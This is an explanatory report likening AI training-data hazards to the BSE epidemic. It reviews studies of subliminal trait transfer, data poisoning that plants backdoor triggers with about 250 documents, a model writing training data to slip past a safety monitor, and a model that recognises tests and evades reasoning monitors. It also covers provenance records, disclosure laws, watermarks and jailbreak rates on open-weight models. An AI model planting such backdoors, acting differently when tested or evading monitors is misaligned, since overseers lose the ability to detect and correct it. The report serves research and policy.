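Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did the closest AI test of the recycling that multiplied BSE, in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5 to prefer owls, had it write number lists, removed everything except digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. That copy wrote the lists used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such chains.

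The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untreated model never did in 300 answers. After the large first drop, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average, too slowly for the researchers to tell whether it would reach zero.

A second measurement was more worrying. The researchers measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's toward that of the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation still had about 57% of the teacher's shift. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift remained in response to every question. Without that prompt, a test that looked only at the model's answers would have missed the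 trait.

The three chains are not a random sample. The group chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable lists. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter discarded almost everything, and the trait died out. A strict filter can therefore stop a trait by leaving too little data to train on, even if it cannot recognise the trait.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar result for seven traits that were openly visible in the training text, including flattery, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. When each new model started afresh and learned from its predecessor's answers, the traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models learned from free-form documents instead, a trait grew noticeably stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. The models in which a trait grew stronger usually wrote worse,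 including one that replied almost entirely in emojis.

Traits did grow reliably in preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe's group trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, and carried the weights over between rounds. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing manner increased with each round and became extreme in some runs. Starting each round from the original weights mostly prevented this.

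BSE seems to differ from the AI experiments because prions multiply inside each calf, so a trace could grow into the full disease. In most of the experiments, nothing rebuilt the trait between generations, so each copy tended to be weaker. Preference training with carried-over weights comes closer to how prions behave, and a developer who updates a live model on a stream of user preferences does something similar.

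The number of affected models can rise even as the trait weakens. If every model in Vo's chains had trained two successors, the tenth generation would contain 1,024 models, each mentioning owls in about a fifth of its answers. A developer can test a teacher model before using it to train others, whereas MAFF could not have stopped the equivalent spread in cattle by testing one cow. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a model learns from several affected teachers.

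### How little planted data is enough

An attacker can deliberately contaminate training data by publishing text designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest models are trained on so much text that planting even this small share would be impractical.

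Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, which does little harm but is easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

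Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. If the effect had depended on the documents' share of the text, that model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest model's share. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000, some 600 times the 250 that were enough.

The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests and planted examples that made the model comply after a trigger. The result depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

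This resembles the infective dose for a calf, which depended on how much infected brain the animal swallowed, not on how much clean feed came with it. But the two cases differ in four ways. One milligram was enough to infect a calf, while 100 documents did not plant the backdoor. The threshold for documents is unknown because only three amounts were tested. Training on clean text partly reversed a backdoor, whereas clean feed did not cure an infected cow. Someone has to plant a document on purpose, while prions spread without anyone intending it. Finally, a mill that spread one infected brain through its feed exposed many calves, each to a smaller dose, but a model trains on every document in its training set, so each developer who collects the same web pages gets the full dose.

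### When clean data makes things worse

Clean data can also make planted data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A student trained on twenty times as many of the German teacher's lists, with no clean ones, answered in German at most 4% of the time.

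The effect went beyond number lists. In one experiment, the training examples showed a model gaming its tests when an instruction invited it to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under an ordinary prompt. When the group trained an image classifier on mislabelled digits marked with a white patch, adding clean examples raised the error rate on patched digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

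Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a trait's strength is a weighted sum of two signals, the task (writing numbers) of size 3 and the trigger (the name Michael) of size 1. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the examples. If every example contains both signals, the fit attributes 90% of the trait to the task and 10% to the trigger, so an unrelated question that mentions Michael brings out only a tenth of the trait. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, push the task's share towards zero, so the fit attributes nearly all of the trait to the trigger.

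This may not conflict with Souly's finding that clean data made little difference to an attack and later weakened it, because the planted data differed. Souly's planted documents showed the unwanted behaviour openly and came with plenty of ordinary text, while Clarke's lists contained no German at all. Clarke's group also found that an attack needs a minimum number of planted examples, however much clean data surrounds them.

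A safety team may test a dataset alone and approve it, but the dataset may become harmful when someone combines it with another. Dilution was also falsely reassuring in the feed mills, though for an unrelated reason.

The second lesson of the BSE epidemic, to find out how small a dose does harm, therefore seems to apply to AI, where it is much easier to follow. Souly's group could measure its backdoor as soon as training ended, whereas the calf experiments took years. But a regulator could not write a single harmful dose into a rule, and a limit set as a fixed percentage of suspect data would use the wrong unit. The harmful amount depends on the behaviour, on the other data and on when the model is trained on the suspect data, and the 13-billion-parameter model was small by the standards of 2026.

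### Reassuring assumptions

The fifth lesson was to revisit the assumptions behind reassuring advice, which officials failed to do with the scrapie theory. Researchers have since weakened several assumptions that could have reassured a company about training on model output. Cloud's group undermined the belief that removing all mention of a trait from the training data removes the trait. Tang's group then weakened the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to pass between them, and Clarke's group showed that clean data does not always dilute planted data.

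*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contradicted another assumption, that a student is safe if it never trains on text from a suspect model. The student learned only from its own answers and a judge model's scores for them, but still picked up the judge's hidden trait. Developers commonly use AI judges this way, so keeping a suspect model's text out of the training data would not be enough if that model also scored the student's answers.

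Some developers test their own assumptions. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety monitor like those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The test was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences and never deployed the resulting models. MAFF could have run a similar test in 1988 by asking someone to try to get ruminant protein into cattle feed through a mill that followed the rules.

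The lesson is only that people who rely on an assumption should know what would overturn it and check whether that has happened. Companies need not revise their safety advice after every such experiment, since they would sometimes be responding to artefacts. Most of this work concerns favourite animals in small models, the effects can vanish when the prompt changes, and the research groups contradict one another on basic points. But AI researchers can run many of the necessary checks in weeks, so a company has less excuse than MAFF had for quoting an out-of-date reassurance.

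Gisler and colleagues suggest getting around the filter's weakness by examining the model that generated the data as well as the data itself. The developer would need to know which model that was.

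## 2023 to 2026: tracing where training data came from

Developers often cannot find out where their training data came from. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, built a dataset called Nemotron-PrismMath from mathematics problems with machine-written solutions, and trained its own language models on it. One of those solutions can influence a new model, then a web page that the model helped to write, and then another developer's training data, with the record of its origin becoming less complete at almost every step.

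### The route of one machine-written solution

PrismMath's card, the description that developers publish with a dataset or model, lists three models that generated its problems and solutions. Two belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and DeepSeek made the third by distilling its R1 model into a Qwen model. Any of the three could have written a given solution, whereas a cattle passport identifies the animal's mother. Developers could record the model, version and instructions that produced each solution. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic speech data, found such records missing and argues that researchers cannot properly work out how an example affected a model without knowing how the example was generated.

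Developers then filter the data, often with another model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes how that second model can be missing from the final model's documentation. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models and datasets, trained its small language model SmolLM3 partly on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, and FineMath's card adds that a classifier, a program that scores pages, chose which ones to keep. Only the classifier's own card shows that it was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

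Once a dataset is on Hugging Face, anyone can copy part of it into another. Its card describes the whole dataset, so someone who takes 5,000 solutions has to record their source separately. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace 83 popular datasets back to their sources, producing a family tree of 430 datasets. One mathematics dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test that developers use to grade models. Its makers had inherited the questions from earlier datasets and never added the test themselves.

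If a hobbyist fine-tunes one of Nvidia's models and uploads the result to Hugging Face, a tag can link it to its parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes this tag, which is the nearest thing in AI to the entry for a cow's mother in cattle records. Uploaders do not always fill it in. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several kinds of information to rebuild the models' family tree, because any single kind could be incomplete.

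Finally, a student asks the hobbyist's model for help with homework and posts the answer on a forum. Even if the software marked the answer as AI-generated, copying and pasting the text is likely to remove the mark. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, later stores the forum page with its address and the date. The next developer receives the mathematics with no sign of the hobbyist's model, Nvidia's model or the Qwen model behind it. Developers are allowed to train on text of unknown origin, whereas a British abattoir must keep an animal without a passport out of the food supply.

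### How complete the records are

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites. MIT News reported in 2024 that more than 70% lacked some licence information and about half had errors. The audit mainly concerned permission to use the data, but information about the data itself has since become scarcer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a shift in downloads from small models that sort or search text, which dominated in 2022, towards large generative models.

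Adhikesaven's group examined four language models whose makers publish unusually full documentation. The researchers spent many hours trying to trace one model by hand, gave up, and built an AI agent to read the papers, cards and code. The agent found 1,654 links to earlier models and datasets that a second AI system confirmed, some in chains eight steps long. For each model, 75% to 82% of the links led outside the organisation that made it.

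Only 28 of the links involved one model starting from another's weights, while 350 involved an earlier model or dataset helping to generate, filter or alter training data. A family tree built from parent tags would therefore miss most of the ways models affect one another.

The developers did not know about some of the links. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that OpenAI's models generated its training data. An appendix mentions another source, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. These figures are minimums because the agent could find only what developers had disclosed somewhere. Companies that publish less probably have gaps that outsiders cannot see.

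Much of the field depends on a few teacher models. In the group's data, Qwen models contributed directly to 167 later models and datasets, and Llama models to 157. A hidden fault in a popular teacher could reach many developers at once, much as material from one infected carcass reached many herds through a rendering plant.

### Disputed distillation

Some companies train on a competitor's output without permission, which gives them a reason to keep no public record of it. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) cites a 2023 report in The Verge that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's technology to build a competitor. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later said this was not deliberate, and that the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek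 and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The owner of a teacher model can count suspicious accounts, but it cannot see what the other company did with the model's answers. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible because AI-written text is common on the web, but an outsider would need DeepSeek's training records to check it. Proving what a company knew is as hard here as it was under the 1988 feed ban. A duty to record which teacher model was used would be easier to enforce, since failing to keep the record would itself be an offence.

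### What the disclosure laws require

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty | Must it identify the source model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | August 2025 (older models by August 2027) | Publish a summary of the training data | Sometimes |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 (older systems by 2 December 2026) | Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content | No |
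| California, AB 2013 | January 2026 | Publish a summary of the datasets used | No |
| China, labelling measures | September 2025 | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's data | Only the service provider |

The EU's public summary of training content comes closest to a cattle passport. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. A company that generated synthetic data, or had someone else generate it, must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used and link to that model's own summary if there is one. It describes other models, including its own unreleased ones, in general terms. In principle, a reader could follow the links from a model to the one that generated its training data, and then to the one before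 that, as investigators trace food under the "one step back" rule.

Much synthetic data falls outside this part of the form. The template excludes AI used to clean or enrich data, so Hugging Face could complete it correctly without mentioning Llama's role in FineMath. Public datasets go in another part, where a company must name only those that make up more than 3% of the public data it used of one type, such as text. It need not say which model wrote them. For pages it scraped itself, a company must list the largest 10% of web domains but need not say how much of the text came from AI.

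The 3% threshold suits copyright, the Commission's main concern, but not the hazards of hidden or planted data. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave a dataset of almost 300 billion tokens unnamed. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that is almost 300 million documents, and Souly's group needed only 250 to plant a backdoor.

Few companies had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. In a search that month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss public project Apertus scored highest. Microsoft's document scored 9% for transparency on synthetic and other data. The Commission could not yet enforce the rule, so the search mostly measured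 what companies do without enforcement.

The mark required by the Act shows only that a machine generated the content. A recent amendment set a compliance deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Crawlers will therefore keep collecting several years' worth of unmarked AI text.

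California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. China's rules require a file's metadata to include the service provider's name or code and a reference number, which is enough for an investigator to trace the file to a company. But those rules mainly protect readers from being deceived, and do little to track data that a company generates privately and uses to train its own models.

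### Signed records and watermarks

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record lists later edits and the tool that made the file, and a cryptographic signature lets software detect changes made to the record or the file since signing. This works well for a photograph that passes between people who want to preserve its history, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot or copying the text. A missing record proves nothing, because most files have never had one.

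A watermark is part of the content itself. In one common design for text, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. The division changes with each word, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key counts the green words. If G of the T words are green, the strength of the evidence is

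z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 130 words in a 200-word answer are green, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. If someone then rewrites the answer and the watermark survives in only half the words, the expected count falls to 115 and z to 2.1. Unmarked text would reach that score about once in 50 times, which is far too often for anyone sorting billions of pages. A passage four times as long would restore the original confidence.

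A watermark can identify the company whose key it matches, which the EU's mark need not do. But detecting the watermark requires that key, so a developer cleaning a crawl would need the cooperation of every company whose models might have generated some of the text. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can also switch the watermark off.

### Detectors and the feed test

AI-text detectors need no cooperation from the model's maker, because they look for statistical patterns in the writing. Early detectors performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it six months later. The best are now much better. When University of Chicago economists compared commercial detectors in 2025, Pangram did best, making almost no errors of either kind on longer passages. Detectors may do worse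 on the web than on clean test passages, because people edit and paraphrase AI text. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) similarly calls watermarks and detectors for music "fallible evidence" that developers must test under the conditions of use.

How much a detector's errors matter depends on the hazard. Suppose AI wrote 330 of every 1,000 English pages, as Visokay's group estimated, and a detector misses 5% of these and wrongly flags 1% of human pages (both assumed figures). Discarding every flagged page removes about 313 AI pages and 7 human ones, which cuts the AI share of the remaining pages to about 2.4%. In Dohmatob's formula for model collapse, the lasting error depends on the square of that share, so it falls by more than 99%. The same detector is much less effective against planted documents. If it misses 5% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through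 can publish 5,000.

MAFF held back its feed test because the test also reacted to ordinary ingredients, and the ministry feared prosecuting an innocent miller. False positives matter less when a developer is cleaning training data, since wrongly discarding a human-written page loses only that page. A detector of AI-generated text can therefore be useful for filtering data well before it is accurate enough to support an accusation.

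Detectors do share the feed test's other weakness, which was that it could not tell brain from harmless trimmings. A detector generally estimates whether AI wrote a passage, but the hidden traits that survive filtering depend on which model wrote it. Lists of numbers contain almost nothing that a prose detector can use. Weckbecker and colleagues could not reliably identify the examples that carried a trait, even when they knew what the trait was. For now, recording the source when a model generates data seems more dependable than trying to work it out afterwards.

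### Pathways that nobody has mapped

The third lesson of BSE was to map every pathway. The EU's form covers the obvious one, training a student model on text the developer ordered from a teacher model. It misses smaller public datasets, AI text from the web and models that filter data. It is unclear whether the form covers models that judge answers. The Allen Institute used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to judge some of the answers its Olmo 3 models gave during training, and the training scripts give more detail than the paper about which ones. A judge can pass a hidden trait to a student through its scores alone, so this pathway deserves a record as much as the teacher's text does.

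In 1988, officials would have had to visit plants to map the uses of cattle tissue. Adhikesaven's agent mapped 2,526 models and datasets from documents on the web. Most of the information missing from those documents should be in companies' training code and configuration files. The obstacle is access, and anyone who has it would still have to ask about filters and judges, which developers may not think of as sources of data.

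### Inspection and recall

MAFF had inspectors for the feed ban but no test and few powers. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

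The AI Office still has no independent way to test a training summary. It can check that a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has said it will not check whether specific works were in the training data. No laboratory method can recover a full list of sources from a finished model, so an inspector must compare the summary with the company's internal records. Oversight is weaker under California's AB 2013, which sets no penalty of its own and gives no agency the job of inspecting developers.

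Outside auditors could do some of this tracing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains do, and that most assessments rely on public information. They want auditors to have secure access to training processes, records and staff. Their proposals are about safety in general, but an auditor with that access could also check which models supplied, filtered or scored the training data.

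The AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This would work for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Datasets are no easier to recall. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links. Its makers withdrew it and later released a cleaned version, but developers had already trained widely used image generators on the original.

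No authority could recall the text that a faulty model had left on the web. Training-data records would at least show which later models had been trained on that text, so that their makers could test them, as officials tested the cohort of the Scottish cow with BSE in 2024.

### Objections to keeping records

Reconstructing old records takes a lot of work, as Adhikesaven's group found, but recording the teacher's name when the data is new takes very little. A 50-character note on each of 100 million examples would take up about five gigabytes. The companies that published no summary in January 2026 included some of the richest in the industry, so it is hard to argue that only rich companies can afford disclosure.

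Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because the choice and mixture of data is part of what makes one model better than another. The Commission accepted this, and the form does not ask for the exact mixture. But food firms keep supplier lists without publishing them and hand them over when the authorities ask, and AI developers could do the same. Cryptography may eventually help too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes methods that could prove facts about training data without revealing it.

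*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that a tool that detects whether someone's writing was in a training set could also help an attacker extract personal details. Naming the model that generated or filtered a dataset carries much less privacy risk. If regulators had to start with one kind of record, those names would probably give the most safety for the least intrusion.

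The hardest objection to tracing training data is that people can copy data without limit and remove its labels, while a cow is in one place at a time and has a tag in each ear. Developers who distil a rival's model against the rival's wishes are unlikely to record it. Records would help mainly with honest developers, but that would still be useful, because honest feed mills spread much of the BSE after the feed ban. Good records let the Allen Institute choose examples by source model when it reused an Nvidia dataset to train Olmo 3. It kept reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models and left out those that involved Llama. It apparently did this because of Llama's licence, but it could remove examples from a faulty teacher model in the same way.

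## 2023 to 2026: harms that appear long after an AI model is released

Records of training data are useful only once someone has noticed a fault, and in AI that can happen long after release. People keep finding abilities in models already in public use, or adding new ones. Copies of a model stay in circulation after its developer wants to withdraw it. Some effects on users build up over months or years. These delays differ in length, and a rule that shortens one may not shorten the others.

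### Abilities that turn up after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as connecting it to a web browser, writing better prompts, or having it produce several answers and keeping the best. The paper converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra computing power a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from training alone.

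Most of the post-training techniques reviewed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On those figures, someone with $1 million could give a $100 million model an improvement that would otherwise have needed $500 million of training. The review involved no new experiments. A technique that helps with one task may also do little for another.

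Developers now build many of these techniques into their products, but people still make discoveries late. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 28 July, 16 weeks later, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported two new cryptographic attacks that the company's researchers had found using the model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

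The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. At the end of October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the model could attack users of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to find the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent releases and cost about $1,000 for each.

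In both cases the researchers may have found the ability somewhat earlier than the publication dates suggest. On this evidence, the delay for a notable ability is about two to four months. That estimate covers only abilities that people have already found.

Better testing before release would shorten this delay, but newer models may be making tests less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than its predecessor had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

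Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and has a test that would catch the fault nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a faulty model would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. This second case is pessimistic, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. But a developer who cannot rule it out should treat a pass as weak evidence of safety, as officials should have treated a negative BSE test on a young cow.

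### Copies that nobody can recall

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a developer's loss of control over open weights as permanent, because anyone can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored. It also stresses the benefits of open weights, which let people keep their data private and let researchers study a model's internals.

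In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations that secure software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published that September, reports that these organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It also reports that GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, can build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found Z.ai's previous version, GLM-5.2, about as capable in cybersecurity as a closed model released four months earlier.

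Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* lists its earlier ones.

| Measured by | Date | Abilities | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | about 3 |
| AISI | most of 2025 | cybersecurity | 6 to 10 |
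| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The gap in cybersecurity has been between four and ten months, and it is unclear whether it is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, but warned in July that this finding could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large improvement Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Barry's larger figure came three months later from different tests.

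Unlike the delay in BSE, this delay helps defenders. Anyone will probably be able to do what the closed model can do within some months, and defenders can use those months to repair their software. MAFF had no early version of the epidemic to study. But the warning works only if the closed model's developer looks for the dangerous ability and tells people about it, and if enough defenders have access.

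The first lesson of BSE, that when feedback takes years a control must be tight from the first day, applies most strongly to open weights. Feedback on a model can arrive within weeks, but the developer can no longer act on it once the weights are public. The developer therefore has to check the model and remove anything it wants to remove before publishing the weights. Its tests should also allow for the cheap improvements that others will make afterwards.

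### Messages recorded now and read later

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws "have always existed", so in a sense the harm began when people first relied on those methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding how they found the flaws.

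The delay matters because an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message without being able to read it. Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, had warned that adversaries were already doing this, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for deciding when to worry. Let S be the number of years a message must stay secret, M the years needed to move to new encryption, and B the years until an attacker can break the old kind. If

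S + M > B

then some messages will become readable while they still matter. Take a hospital that sends records which must stay private for 20 years, needs three years to change its systems, and faces an attacker who will succeed in ten. The sum is 23, well over ten, so anything the attacker records in the next three years will be exposed. Changing systems in six months would cut the amount exposed by about five-sixths but would do nothing for messages the attacker already holds. Beef that people had eaten before March 1996 posed the same kind of problem, since no later rule could take it back.

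Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the switch of their own systems to the first half of 2027. They expect other laboratories to be able to make similar discoveries. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this kind of mathematics, but if the gap is the same six to seven months as in cybersecurity, an open model could find the same weaknesses by the middle of 2027. Many organisations will take longer to switch. A presidential order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with a deadline of 2030 for the encryption keys of their most important systems and 2031 for digital signatures. Keys are more urgent because an attacker who breaks one can read messages recorded earlier, while breaking a signature mostly helps with future forgeries.

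There is still limited reason for alarm. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA told operators to remove several common methods from its most sensitive systems but did not say that anyone had broken them. The agency also suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. The discovery came from testing before release, which gave defenders a warning.

### Slow effects on people

Some harms arise from months of ordinary use, without an attacker or any new ability in the model. The best-known evidence concerns doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. It counted only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least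 one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The researchers compared two periods, so they could not separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed between them. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Trials of such tools usually show higher detection rates, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rate here. The result is a reason to run a trial that randomly assigns some doctors to routine AI use and then tests everyone without it.

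If the decline is real, it appeared within three months, but patients would be harmed much later because an adenoma usually takes about a decade to become cancer. Corley, Jensen and colleagues found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that a patient would later develop bowel cancer. At that rate, a fall of six points would correspond to a risk about 20% higher. The Polish centres could detect the decline early only because they already recorded detection rates. Cancer counts would not have shown it for years.

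Researchers know less about how AI affects students. In November 2026 *Education Week* reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI and learning. Only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The other papers may accurately describe how students use AI, but they cannot show whether it changed what students learned, because students who choose to use AI differ from those who don't.

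A good causal study can be quick. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned classes of Turkish high-school students, nearly a thousand in all, to practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam that neither group could use AI for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The trial shows that a chatbot harmed learning in those classes over a few sessions, but not whether the loss lasts or grows over years of use.

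Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are harder to study. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October, 25 months after the launch. The company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, more than three years after it opened the service. A lawsuit can provide important evidence about the product's design by revealing what a chatbot wrote to one child, but it cannot show whether users die more often than similar people who never used the service.

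A product with many users will also have many distressed users, whether or not it harms anyone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT had helped, harmed or left unaffected.

Experiments have had mixed results. A group led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness over a week. In a four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study could not show what would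 have happened without one. Neither experiment lasted long enough to reveal a harm that takes a year or two to develop.

### Doubling use and delayed harm

The arithmetic that hid BSE also applies to a product whose use is growing quickly. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months and a harm appears after two years of use. The number of users doubles four times in two years, so there are 2⁴ = 16 users for each one who has reached two years. If a million people have reached two years and one in 1,000 of them has been harmed, doctors could find 1,000 cases. Another 15 million people are already using the product, and 15,000 of them will be harmed if they keep using it.

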